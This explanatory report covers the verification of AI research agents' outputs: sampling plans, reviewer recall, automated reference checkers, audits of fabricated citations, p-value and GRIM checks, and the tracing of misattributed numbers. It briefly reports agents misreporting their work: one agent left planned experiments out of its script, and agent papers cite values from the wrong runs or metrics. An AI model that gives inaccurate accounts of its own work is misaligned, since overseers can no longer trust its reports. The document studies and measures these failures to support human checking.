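Teams often sample claims instead of whole outputs, because a claim takes minutes to check and an output takes hours. But claims from the same paper tend to be right or wrong together. For example, an agent that reads the wrong result file may get an entire table wrong. Thirty claims from one paper therefore provide less information than thirty claims from thirty papers.

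Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if an error in one claim is no guide to the other claims in the same paper, and 1 if a paper's claims are either all right or all wrong. With *m* claims from each paper, the number of independent claims that the sample is worth is roughly

total claims / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Suppose a reader checks 300 claims, 30 from each of 10 papers, and the correlation between errors in the same paper (ρ) is 0.2. Dividing 300 by 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8 gives an effective sample of about 44 independent claims. If all 300 claims are correct, the 95% upper bound on the share of wrong claims is about 6.6%, whereas the rule of three would give 1% for 300 independent claims.

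Spreading the checks over more papers helps. Three claims from each of 100 papers give about as much information as 214 independent claims. But the reader then has to open 100 sets of files, which takes time. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to become familiar with a paper's files and 2 minutes to check each claim.

| Sampling plan | Total minutes | Independent claims it is worth | Minutes per independent claim |
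|---|---|---|---|
| 30 claims from each of 10 papers | 800 | 44 | 18 |
| 6 claims from each of 50 papers | 1,600 | 150 | 11 |
| 3 claims from each of 100 papers | 2,600 | 214 | 12 |

About six claims per paper is the most efficient choice under these assumptions. A higher correlation (ρ) would favour fewer claims per paper, and slower access to the files would favour more. A team has to estimate ρ from earlier audits that found errors, because a clean sample contains no information about whether errors cluster. With only ten papers, the correction for clustering is rough. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found that in small samples, standard intervals contained the true value less often than they should, even after an adjustment for clustering.

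A low error rate among claims can also mean a high error rate among papers. If 1% of claims were wrong, independently of one another, 77% of papers with 147 numerical claims would contain at least one wrong number. That share is lower if the errors cluster in fewer papers, and not every wrong number is a material error. A team that wants to know how many papers it would have to send back needs to sample whole papers rather than individual claims.

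### Reviewers who miss errors

Reviewers overlook some errors, so the error rate they observe is too low. If a reviewer has recall *r* and raises no false alarms, they will mark about *r* × *p* of the outputs as wrong, where *p* is the true error rate. Dividing the observed rate or its upper bound by *r* corrects for this. After 300 checks that find no errors, the upper bound is 1% for a perfect reviewer and 2% for one who recognises half of the bad outputs.

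False alarms push the other way. If the reviewer wrongly marks a share *f* of the sound outputs, the corrected error rate is

*p* = (share marked wrong − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

The check in the introductory table had a recall of 80%, marked 10% of sound outputs as wrong, and marked 24 of 100 outputs as wrong overall. The formula gives (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20, which is the true error rate in that example.

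Missed errors affect acceptance sampling more than they affect a simple estimate. Participants in the Magentic-UI study recognised little more than half of the wrong outputs. If reviewers catch exactly half, a batch with a 12% error rate appears to have a 6% rate, and they would accept it under the 52-item plan 62% of the time instead of 11.5%. They would also miss half of the errors when they read a rejected batch in full, so the plan's ceiling of 3.7% would no longer hold.

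To make the correction, a team has to estimate its reviewers' recall, and that estimate is uncertain too. If reviewers find 10 of 20 planted errors, their true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, so the corrected bound after 300 clean checks could be anywhere from 1.4% to 3.7%. Because of the low-prevalence effect, the test will also tend to overstate recall if errors are more common in it than in ordinary work.

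### How many clean checks justify stopping

At some error rate, checking costs more than it saves. Lijo derives this threshold from three quantities: the average time it takes to find an error that is present (κ), the time to repair it (*R*) and the cost in minutes if it escapes (*c*). At the start of a check, each minute has a chance of about *p*/κ of turning up an error, and finding one saves *c* − *R* minutes. The minute is worth spending only if the expected saving exceeds one minute, so checking pays when

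*p* > κ / (*c* − *R*)

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and an error that isn't caught takes up 600. The threshold is 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%. To be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below that, a team needs to check 352 outputs on the same kind of task and find no errors.

The number of clean checks needed depends heavily on the stakes. If a missed error wastes an hour instead of ten, the threshold rises to 10% and 29 clean checks are enough. If it wastes a hundred hours, the team needs about 3,600. The model measures harm only in minutes, which suits a wrong figure in an internal memo better than an error that could injure a patient.

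Even a good agent will often fail this test. An agent with a true error rate of 0.4%, less than half the threshold, has only a 24% chance of producing 352 sound outputs in a row. If reviewers find one error, the team needs 558 checks in total to reach the same bound, and it should plan for that possibility before it starts. A team that restarts the count after each error will eventually certify a bad agent. If reviewers recognise only half of the bad outputs, the team needs about 700 checks with no errors found, instead of 352.

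A group that produces ten outputs a week would need 35 weeks to collect 352, and by then it might well be using a different agent. Few small teams will therefore be able to use a sample to justify ending review of high-stakes work, although a service that handles thousands of similar tasks a month could collect enough outputs in weeks. Such a service would still want to read a few outputs afterwards. If the error rate jumped to 10% after a model update, someone who read five outputs a week would find a bad one after about two weeks on average.

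### Spot-checks in practice

Researchers tend to use much smaller samples. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents carry out a meta-analysis of how well people perform when they work with AI, pooling the results of many experiments. The agents screened 15,495 records by title and abstract, passed 2,403 on for full reading and kept 420 papers. From these they extracted 1,955 effect sizes, the standardised differences in performance that the analysis combines.

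The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each of the three steps. They then had an audit agent, running on Claude Fable 5.1, recheck its own random sample of 30 papers per step. The agents it audited ran on OpenAI's GPT models. The audit agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after full reading. It found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in the extracted data.

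If the audit agent missed nothing, 30 clean papers put the upper bound on the error rate at 9.5%, so nearly 40 of the 420 papers could still contain a wrong number. The sample would almost certainly have exposed a badly broken extraction step, since at a 20% error rate, the chance of drawing 30 clean papers is about 1 in 800. But if 2% of the papers had errors, more than half of such audits would find no errors.

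Agreement was 83% rather than 100% because the audit agent could not open the full text of five papers, so those disagreements are incomplete checks rather than errors. The agent confirmed the other 25 decisions, which gives an upper bound of about 11% on the error rate if papers behind paywalls are no harder to judge than the rest.

At the screening step, a random sample of 30 records is weakest at detecting eligible papers that were wrongly excluded, which would also be the hardest mistake to notice later. The agents excluded about 13,100 records, 84% of the total, so the sample would contain about 25 exclusions. Even if all 25 were correct, more than a thousand of the excluded records could be eligible papers. A separate, larger sample of the exclusions would give a more precise estimate.

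Vaccaro and colleagues describe their own checks as a sanity check and note that they were not independent raters. They also point out that models from different families may make similar errors, so agreement between two agents could overstate accuracy. They call for larger independent audits.

Advice to individual researchers usually comes as a percentage. MIDAS's *Checking AI Output*, a chapter in a guide to using AI in research, suggests that researchers writing an AI-assisted literature review verify the 20 to 30 percent of citations that anchor their core argument and spot-check the rest. Starting with these citations is sensible because errors in them do the most damage. But they are not a random sample, so a clean result for them doesn't show how accurate the others are. If a review has 40 citations and the researcher verifies the 10 most important ones plus a random 5 of the remaining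 30, a clean result still allows for as many as 12 wrong citations among those 30.

MIDAS also proposes an exercise in which researchers compare five citations from a recent piece of AI-assisted writing with their sources, then use the result to judge how much verification their work needs. Five citations are enough to reveal a serious problem. If two of five randomly chosen citations are wrong, the researcher can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at least 7.6%, which is ample reason to check the rest. If all five are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 45%, so the researcher has no good reason to check less.

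## Automated checks of references

Software can look up every entry in a reference list in a minute or two, while a reader who spot-checks five citations leaves the rest unchecked. Most reference checkers test whether a cited work exists and whether the entry describes it correctly. Checking whether the work supports the citing sentence is harder and requires a different kind of tool.

### How a reference checker works

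CiteTracer, a tool that Li, Lin and Ma describe in *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), works through a reference list in stages. It first extracts the entries. For a PDF, a text-recognition model finds the reference list and transcribes each entry. A language model then compares the transcription with an image of the entry and splits it into fields such as title, authors, year and venue (the journal or conference). Many entries also have an identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code that publishers assign to an article) or a number from the preprint server arXiv. CiteTracer can also read BibTeX files, which store references with the fields already separate.

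The tool then looks for the cited work, starting with the sources that take the fewest resources to search. It first checks a local copy of DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and references it has already confirmed. Next it follows any DOI, arXiv number or web link in the entry. If that isn't enough, it queries eight bibliographic databases at once, including Crossref, Semantic Scholar and PubMed. It searches the general web last.

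A working DOI doesn't prove that a reference is correct, because it may lead to a different paper. CiteTracer therefore compares the reference with each record it finds, field by field. It uses fixed rules to ignore harmless differences, such as capitalization and standard abbreviations of conference names. If every other detail matches, the tool accepts the reference without using a language model. Otherwise, a model judges the remaining differences. The model should accept an initial in place of a first name, for example, but not an extra co-author.

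CiteTracer gives each reference one of three verdicts. REAL means the reference matches a known work, apart from formatting. HALLUCINATED means a field contradicts the records or the tool found no evidence of the work. POTENTIAL is for cases a person should check, such as a nickname in place of an author's first name, a blog post that no bibliographic database covers, or page numbers that no database lists. The tool uses a separate prompt for each kind of case. When Li and colleagues replaced these prompts with a single general one, the F1 score for POTENTIAL cases, which combines precision and recall, fell from 95.8 to 20.8 out of 100.

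CiteTracer reaches a verdict after each stage of the search but stops early only if the verdict is REAL. One matching record shows that a work exists, but a search may fail only because the database doesn't cover the work. Good references in the major databases therefore take little work to check, while invented or obscure ones go through the whole search. In Li and colleagues' main test, fixed rules settled about 62% of the references, and 35% went on to the models that judge unclear cases. The tool checked about one reference every two seconds, so 1,000 references would take a little over half an hour.

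Once a tool has the DOI, it can also look for retractions. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) recommends checking each DOI against the Retraction Watch database, which has more than 60,000 entries, because a language model may cite a paper that the journal has withdrawn.

### Two tests with very different results

Li and colleagues tested CiteTracer on 2,450 references that they made from real ones. Of these, 1,023 were correct apart from harmless formatting changes, 1,156 had an added error in one field, and 271 were ambiguous. CiteTracer gave the right verdict for 97.6% of the references from BibTeX files and 96.1% from PDFs. From PDFs, it accepted only 2 of 1,132 bad references, but it labelled 69 of 1,015 good ones HALLUCINATED, a false-alarm rate of 6.8%. GPT-5.5, a general chatbot, did almost as well, finding 90% of the bad references in the PDFs and wrongly flagging 5% of the good ones.

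Li and colleagues also ran CiteTracer on 957 references that conference organisers had identified as fabricated. It labelled 97.1% of them HALLUCINATED and the rest POTENTIAL. The set contained no genuine references, so this test could not measure how often CiteTracer wrongly flags them.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five other tools on 104 references from three documents. They had verified every reference by hand and found problems in 33.

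| Tool | Bad references flagged, of 33 | Good references flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

HalRef flagged good references about as often as bad ones, so its flags were useless in this test. This may be because it expects papers in the format of one particular conference. These rates are all rough, since a single document supplied 26 of the 33 bad references. Even so, the lowest false-alarm rate in the table is four times CiteTracer's.

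Hallucinator, the only tool in both tests, found 27% of the bad references and flagged 17% of the good ones in Li and colleagues' PDFs, compared with 88% and 39% here. Much of the gap between CiteTracer and the other tools may therefore come from differences between the tests.

One reason is how an error is defined. About two thirds of the bad references in Li and colleagues' benchmark have the right title and authors but a wrong venue, year, identifier or other detail. Hallucinator relies mainly on titles and authors, so it misses most of these. Whether that matters depends on what the check is for. Few people would send a report back because a year is off by one, but many would if a cited paper did not exist.

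Database coverage also favoured CiteTracer. Li and colleagues took their good references from sources such as Crossref and DBLP, which CiteTracer also searches, so the tool could nearly always find them. Ordinary reference lists include books, government reports and articles in journals that the databases don't index. A checker may report these as missing even though they exist.

PDF extraction causes false alarms too. CiteTracer wrongly labeled 34 good references HALLUCINATED when it read BibTeX files and 69 when it read PDFs. In *The 17% Gap*, İlter (2026) ran an automated check on 5,514 citations in 50 survey papers about AI and could not match 939 of them to any known work. İlter attributed 737 of these failures (78.5%) to text garbled by PDF extraction, such as DOIs cut off in the middle. A team that uses agents can avoid most of these false alarms by requiring a BibTeX file with every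 report.

A better test would mix naturally occurring errors with ordinary good references. *CiteAudit* (2026) partly does this with a benchmark that contains both generated and real citation errors and has human-validated labels. According to Li and colleagues, its labels are only "right" or "wrong", so it can't test how well a tool identifies unclear cases.

### False alarms when few references are bad

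Almost a third of the references in Badalova and Mayr's documents were bad, which is an unusually high share. If only 10 of 1,000 references were bad, a checker with CheckIfExist's error rates would flag 9 of them along with 474 good references, so only about 2% of its flags would be right.

| Error rates taken from | Bad references flagged, of 10 | Good references flagged, of 990 | Share of flags that are right | Hours to clear the flags |
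|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 9 | 474 | 2% | 16 |
| CiteTracer, reading PDFs | 10 | 67 | 13% | 2.6 |
| CiteTracer, reading BibTeX | 10 | 33 | 23% | 1.4 |

The last column assumes two minutes per flag. CiteTracer would also mark just over 20 good references as POTENTIAL, which would take another 45 minutes to check. Looking up all 1,000 references by hand would take 33 hours, so even CheckIfExist would halve the work. But a person who finds one real problem in every fifty flags may well start clearing them without much thought, as people do when they search for anything rare.

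*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined references in computing education research. An initial screen produced 464 candidates, and the researchers confirmed 30 of them, about 6%, as hallucinated. They counted a reference only if they could verify that some of its details were fabricated, so a few of the others may also have been hallucinated. One confirmed case had the title and venue of a real paper, but none of the listed authors had written it.

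### Invented references in published papers

Two large audits in 2026 estimated how common invented references are in the scientific literature. They used nearly opposite methods.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an automated check of biomedical references in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They examined 2.47 million open-access papers from January 2023 to February 2026, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). The papers contained 125.6 million references, of which they could check the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier. Their software retrieved the record for each identifier and compared it with the reference. If the two didn't match and further filters didn't explain the mismatch, the software searched for the cited title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The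 reference counted as fabricated if the title appeared in none of them; otherwise, only the identifier was wrong.

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

*Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (CIDRAP, 2026) reports that the system's precision was 91%, which is remarkable given that only about one in 24,000 references counted as fabricated. If that precision applies to the final count, the software wrongly flagged about 4 in every million good references. The error rate was this low because the software flagged a reference only if its identifier led elsewhere and its title was missing from four databases.

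Such strict rules probably lower recall, which the team did not estimate. An invented work has no identifier of its own, so many invented references may be among the 23% that the audit left out. In *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, also told Retraction Watch that the letter lacked considerable detail about its methods. The researchers had validated the approach on 500 records.

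Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, took 111 million references from four collections of papers and searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. About 4.9% had no match. This fell to 2.3% after they removed entries that were unlikely to be academic works, and to 1.5% after they extracted the remaining titles again. More than two thirds of the original failures therefore came from non-academic sources and faulty extraction. A Google Scholar search then found some of the remaining titles. They did not try to decide whether any particular reference was invented.

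Automated checks always leave some real references unmatched, so Zhao and colleagues used the unmatched rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the increase since then. They estimated that by August 2025, 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central (biomedicine) and 1.91% on SSRN (mostly social science and law) were invented. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these collections would have gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

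This method estimates the rate of bad references without anyone having to clear thousands of flags by hand, but it can't identify which references are bad. Anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022 would also raise the estimate. The estimate could also be too low, because Zhao and colleagues accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. An invented reference that had spread from paper to paper could therefore pass as a real but poorly indexed paper. *GhostCite* (2026), an analysis of 2.2 million citations, found the same invented work in 16 independent papers, according to *sciwrite-lint*.

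Both audits cover PubMed Central, but the Lancet audit found a much lower rate of fabricated references, about 51 per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. With an average of 39 checked references per paper, that is 0.013% of references, about a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' estimate for a few months earlier. References without identifiers probably explain much of the difference. The Lancet audit's strict filters may explain some of it, and part of the increase Zhao and colleagues found could be real works missing from the databases.

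Papers with invented references usually have only one or two, as did 91% of the affected papers in the Lancet audit. If one of a paper's 40 references is fake, a reader who checks 5 at random has only a 12.5% chance of finding it. Checking all 40 with a tool is much more effective, even if the tool is imperfect.

The same trend appears at AI conferences. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every 2024 and 2025 paper from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing, and found invented references in nearly 300 of them. Half of those 300 papers were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences.

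### How conferences and archives respond

Ordinary screening stops few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and were later published in journals, and 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

Some venues have begun to punish authors for fabricated references. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rejected 647 submissions to its 2026 meeting without full review for this reason. Li and colleagues collected 807 fabricated references from these submissions, about 1.2 per submission, so a single one was often enough for rejection. Badalova and Mayr report that ACL found citations to non-existent works in the final versions of more than 100 papers it had accepted for 2026, and issued a statement on rejecting such papers.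 According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, arXiv threatens a one-year ban for authors who leave unchecked AI output, including invented sources, in their manuscripts.

Penalties like these make false alarms much more serious. If CiteTracer's errors occurred at random, a PDF with 50 good references would have a 97% chance of at least one false alarm. Li and colleagues advise people to verify every flag before an editorial decision and not to treat a bibliographic error as proof of misconduct.

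Experts also disagree about whether one invented reference justifies retracting a paper. Two former editors of medical journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argued in *The Lancet* that journals should retract any paper that contains one. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction may be more proportionate if the paper has only one or two and its main findings don't depend on them.

A team that checks its own agents' work can use these tools more freely, because a false alarm takes a couple of minutes to clear up and doesn't lose anyone a publication. The team also has reason to follow up a confirmed fake, because the agent can't have read a paper that doesn't exist, and whatever the report attributes to that paper needs another source.

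### Checking whether a source supports a claim

To catch errors like ChemCrow's, where the cited papers were real but didn't support the claims, a checker has to read the source and compare it with the sentence that cites it.

*Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that checks references in three steps. First, a language model isolates the part of a sentence that a given source has to support, since the sentence may also cite other papers or add the writer's own conclusion. The model rewrites that part with "The study" as the subject and joins separate points with "and" so that the next steps don't overlook one.

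To find evidence, the system then splits the full text of the source into sentences, and a language model selects up to ten that bear on the claim. Language models sometimes paraphrase when they should quote, so a program looks for each selected sentence in the original text and discards any it can't find. Fewer than 0.1% of the selected sentences fail this test.

Finally, a classifier compares the claim with the evidence and labels the citation as accurate, a minor error or a major error. A citation is accurate if the source fully supports the claim. It is a minor error if the claim goes somewhat too far, for instance by generalising beyond the people studied. It is a major error if the source is about something else, does not contain the point, gives different values or contradicts the claim.

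He and colleagues tested the system with 1,444 citations that three experts had labelled. Their system raised the average F1 score across 18 classifiers by 10% to 12% compared with an older method that used the original sentence. The quality of the evidence mattered far more than the wording of the claim given to the classifier. If the search misses the right passage, even a good classifier will probably reject a correct citation. A checker limited to the abstract by a paywall will often lack that passage.

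The experts did not always agree with one another either. Their agreement was 0.75, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Whether a claim goes "somewhat too far" is partly a matter of judgement, so a checker's label can differ from a human's without being clearly wrong.

A narrower check is possible if research agents keep records of what they read. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three open-source systems in which several agents search, take notes and write. They compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received, which is much less text than all the original sources. The method first looks for passages that support the sentence. It then tests whether the passages with citations are enough on their own, and whether the sentence keeps those citations. Its verdict matched the human label for 76%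 of the 50 sentences tested.

In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, 85% of the errors in the final reports began with the main agent, which assembles the text. About 31% of that agent's errors were statements its material did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out the source of something it had read. A claim that fails a citation check is therefore not necessarily false.

Agents that summarised one document at a time made far fewer mistakes. AI-Q's search agent had an error rate of 4% when it copied excerpts from single pages and 62% when it summarised all the results of a search together. Hirsch and colleagues gave the report-writing agents original excerpts instead of another agent's notes, and told the main agent not to use uncited material. Together, these changes raised the share of claims with adequate citations by 5 percentage points.

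### How often agents and people miscite

*DeepTRACE* (2025) defines citation accuracy as the share of citations whose source supports the statement. In its worked example, four of seven citations are accurate, so the score is 57%. Recent measurements for research agents range from below 57% to above 90%, mainly because they use different models and standards.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the claim in only 39% of cases for the worst of these models, GPT-5 Mini, and 77% for the best, Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who clicked on a few links and skimmed the pages would greatly overestimate how often they support the claims.

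More searching made the citations worse. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. A long list of working links therefore doesn't show that a report is reliable.

These scores may be too harsh. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the preceding uncited sentences, including any the agent had not meant it to support. The AI judge also failed any claim it was uncertain about. The models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better.

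Scores are higher on less strict tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that accuracy was 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search on an earlier benchmark that checked whether the cited web page supported the claim.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) asked agents unsolved questions in biomedicine. Nearly all of their citations were to real records, and the exceptions were clinical-trial numbers made up by one model, GLM-5.1. Two AI judges then checked whether the cited papers supported the claims. One judge found that 15.9% of citations were to real papers that did not support the claim, and the other found 10.6%. For DeepSeek-V4, which produced most of the citations, the rates were 13.1% and 7.6%, so one judge's rate was about 1.7 times the other's. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may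 have rejected claims that the body of the paper supports.

Human authors also miscite sources. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 citations against their sources. They estimate that 16.9% were wrong in some way and that 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. A typical minor error was a reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Error rates have not fallen since the 1980s.

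The 8% rate of serious errors is slightly below the wrong-paper rates in *OpenBioRQ*, but the tasks and definitions differ too much for this comparison to show that agents are worse than people. The 8% rate does suggest that a team shouldn't assume that its own staff cite accurately, or that an agent can safely copy a claim about a study from another paper's summary.

Unsupported citations are much more common than invented ones, so even a mediocre checker can be useful. Suppose it finds 80% of the bad citations and wrongly flags 20% of the good ones. If 150 of 1,000 citations are bad, it raises 290 flags, and 120 of them (41%) are correct. If only 10 were bad, it would raise 206 flags, and 8 would be correct. Checking one of these flags takes longer than checking whether a reference exists, because someone has to read the source, but a checker like He and colleagues' can supply the ten sentences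 it relied on as a starting point.

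## Automated checks of statistics and reported numbers

Software can find a wrong number from the text alone if it contradicts other numbers in the same paper. A checker has to open the experiment's files to find a wrong number that is consistent with the rest of the paper. Human authors rarely hand over all of those files, but an agent can, so a team can check an agent's numbers more strictly than a journal can check a human author's.

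### Recomputing p-values

Studies in psychology and medicine often report a statistical test as three numbers: a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which usually depend on the sample size) and a *p*-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. The first two determine the third, so a program can recompute the *p*-value and compare it with the one in the paper.

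The best-known program of this kind is statcheck, which Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) describe in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*. The program converts an article to plain text, searches for test results in American Psychological Association (APA) format, recomputes each *p*-value and marks those that don't match the reported value. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, gives the example "F(1,23)=4.5, p=.23". The recomputed *p*-value is .045, which is below the conventional significance threshold of .05, so the error makes a significant result look non-significant.

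Statcheck allows for rounding. If a paper reports *t*(28) = 2.0 and *p* < .05, recomputing from exactly 2.0 gives a *p*-value of .055, so the reported *p*-value looks like an error. But the authors may have rounded 2.05 down to 2.0, and the *p*-value for 2.05 is .0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on more than 250,000 *p*-values from eight psychology journals. Half of the papers with results statcheck could read contained at least one inconsistent *p*-value, and one in eight contained an inconsistency that may have changed the conclusion.

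To validate statcheck, researchers compared it with a manual check of 49 articles. It read only 67.5% of the 1,148 results found manually. Most of the others were in tables or had another figure, such as an effect size, between the test statistic and the *p*-value. Of the results it read, statcheck marked 7.2% as inconsistent, compared with 4.3% in the manual check. Much of the difference came from 11 *p*-values correctly adjusted for multiple tests and another 11 reported as ".000", which statcheck counts as an error because a *p*-value can't be exactly zero.

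In a 2017 postscript to *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016), Schmidt, a critic of the program, drew a harsher conclusion from a later validation by the same team. Schmidt counted 29 correct flags and 19 false alarms among 1,120 test results, and estimated that statcheck had missed 27 errors. This gives a recall of 52%, and a precision of 60% for its "wrong" verdicts. Statcheck did not recognise 435 of the results, which probably explains most of the misses.

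Böschen tested statcheck's format requirement with 187 short text strings. The program skipped results with a semicolon in place of a comma, square brackets around the degrees of freedom, or a comma in a large number. When Böschen used each upper- and lower-case letter in turn as the name of the test statistic, statcheck detected 46 of the 52 results but misread 43 of those as chi-square tests. Typing errors often break the format too, so the program can skip a mistyped result without warning.

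A team can avoid many of these problems by telling its agents to report every test in APA format, and by comparing the number of results statcheck read with the number in the paper. These steps don't help with papers that contain no tests. Abuah (2026), in *TACET*, cites a survey of 180 experimental papers on language processing, only 63 of which checked statistical significance. Much of the research that agents currently do is computational work of this kind.

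### Impossible means

GRIM (Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means) checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. Suppose 28 people answer a question on a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 5, and the paper reports a mean of 3.47. Their answers would have to add up to 28 × 3.47 = 97.16, but the sum must be a whole number. A total of 97 gives a mean of 3.46 and a total of 98 gives 3.50, so no set of 28 answers has a mean of 3.47. A related test, GRIMMER, applies the same reasoning to standard deviations.

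GRIM can catch a smaller share of errors as the number of answers grows. With 28 answers, only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals can occur, so a random wrong value has a 72% chance of being impossible. That chance falls to 50% with 50 answers and to zero with 100 or more. Averaging over several questions has the same effect as adding people. If each of the 28 people answered four questions, the mean would cover 112 answers, and GRIM could not rule out any value with two decimals.

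GRIM usually raises false alarms because it was given wrong information about the data. If only 19 of the 28 people had answered the question, a mean of 3.47 would be possible, since 66/19 rounds to 3.47. Someone therefore has to find out how many people answered each question and whether the answers had to be whole numbers.

Neither GRIM nor statcheck can detect a real result reported for the wrong experiment. A mean copied from another group of 28 people is still a possible mean for 28 people, and a test result copied in full from another analysis still has a consistent *p*-value.

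### Current toolkits

Newer tools cover more kinds of numbers or combine several checks. The tool *effectcheck* (Feldman, 2026) extends consistency checks to effect sizes and confidence intervals. Metacheck, a package from the developers' group Scienceverse, has 26 modules for items such as *p*-values, effect sizes, references and funding statements (Research Transparency Check, 2026). It includes statcheck. Each module gives a short summary and a traffic-light colour. In one example from Scienceverse, the light is red because the paper reports one of three *p*-values imprecisely.

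A red light may therefore mean poor reporting rather than a wrong number. Metacheck's developers ask each module's author to publish how many cases the module found, missed and wrongly flagged. The beta version came out in June 2026, and a month later the project was still preparing a paper on the validated modules. An earlier version carried a warning that false positives and negatives would occur "at unknown rates".

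*RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that compares a paper with the plan registered before the study. The user first chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the main outcome. The software splits both documents into short passages and finds the ones most relevant to each item. A language model then decides whether the paper follows the plan, departs from it or gives too little information to tell. The user sees the passages next to each verdict and can check it quickly. A report takes 1 to 10 minutes and costs about 40 cents.

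As of January 2026, Cummins and colleagues had not finished a formal evaluation of RegCheck. They advise users to verify every result, although the tool often caught deviations that members of their own team had missed. Preliminary results from a similar task, presented at the Peer Review Congress, give a rough idea of RegCheck's likely accuracy. Language models compared the outcomes in early and final versions of 150 clinical-trial registrations. They matched outcomes between versions almost perfectly and detected changes to the details with 87% to 95% accuracy. At 88% accuracy, they would misjudge whether a given detail had changed for about 100 of the 832 matched outcomes.

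Agents don't normally register their studies, but a team can have the agent save its plan before the first run and can then compare the paper with that plan. The comparison might have exposed the four experiments that Claude Fable 5 planned but left out of its launch script.

Language models can also read results that don't fit statcheck's format, but they are less reliable with numbers than with descriptions. *Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) compared experts' labels with the output of a system that extracts information from clinical trials. In published results, the system correctly identified 29 of 30 treatments and 21 of 22 *p*-values, but only 19 of 30 confidence intervals and 10 of 16 percentages. Most passages with numerical results contained several numbers, so the right answer was sometimes unclear.

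Another method detects invented tables. *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) reports that language models imitate a table's headings and labels well but produce less natural digits. Its detector uses a language model to measure how unusual the digits are compared with the labels, and combines this with simpler signs such as repeated or overly regular values. Given one fabricated and one genuine paper, it would rank the fabricated one as more suspicious about 99% of the time if GPT-4o had written it. The figure was 88% for GPT-5.2, a newer model whose papers were not in the detector's training data. Three doctoral students who judged single tables scored 66% on the same measure.

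All the genuine papers in this test had human authors, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise tables that an AI model wrote. It might then flag an agent's genuine results. It is also unlikely to detect a number that came from a real experiment but appears in the wrong place in the paper.

### Misattributed and invented numbers

To find out where unsupported numbers come from, Alfaqeeh and colleagues went back to the papers and files from *Into the Unknown*. They took 256 numbers from 18 submissions and tried to trace each one by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. The other 211 fell into three groups:

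| Label | Claims | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | 158 | A result file gives this value for the quantity described |
| Wrong source | 47 | The value appears only for another experiment, metric or run |
| Not found | 6 | No file supports the value |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were in the agent's files. The estimate for all the numbers in these papers is lower, at 81%, because the sample deliberately included extra claims that were easy to trace. The six missing numbers weren't necessarily invented, since an agent may have calculated a value while writing and never saved it.

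The wrong-source numbers included several kinds of mistake:

| What the paper reported | What the value was in the files |
|---|---|
| The error of the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| An average over three random seeds | The result for a single seed |
| The error of a control condition | The error of another condition |
| An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |

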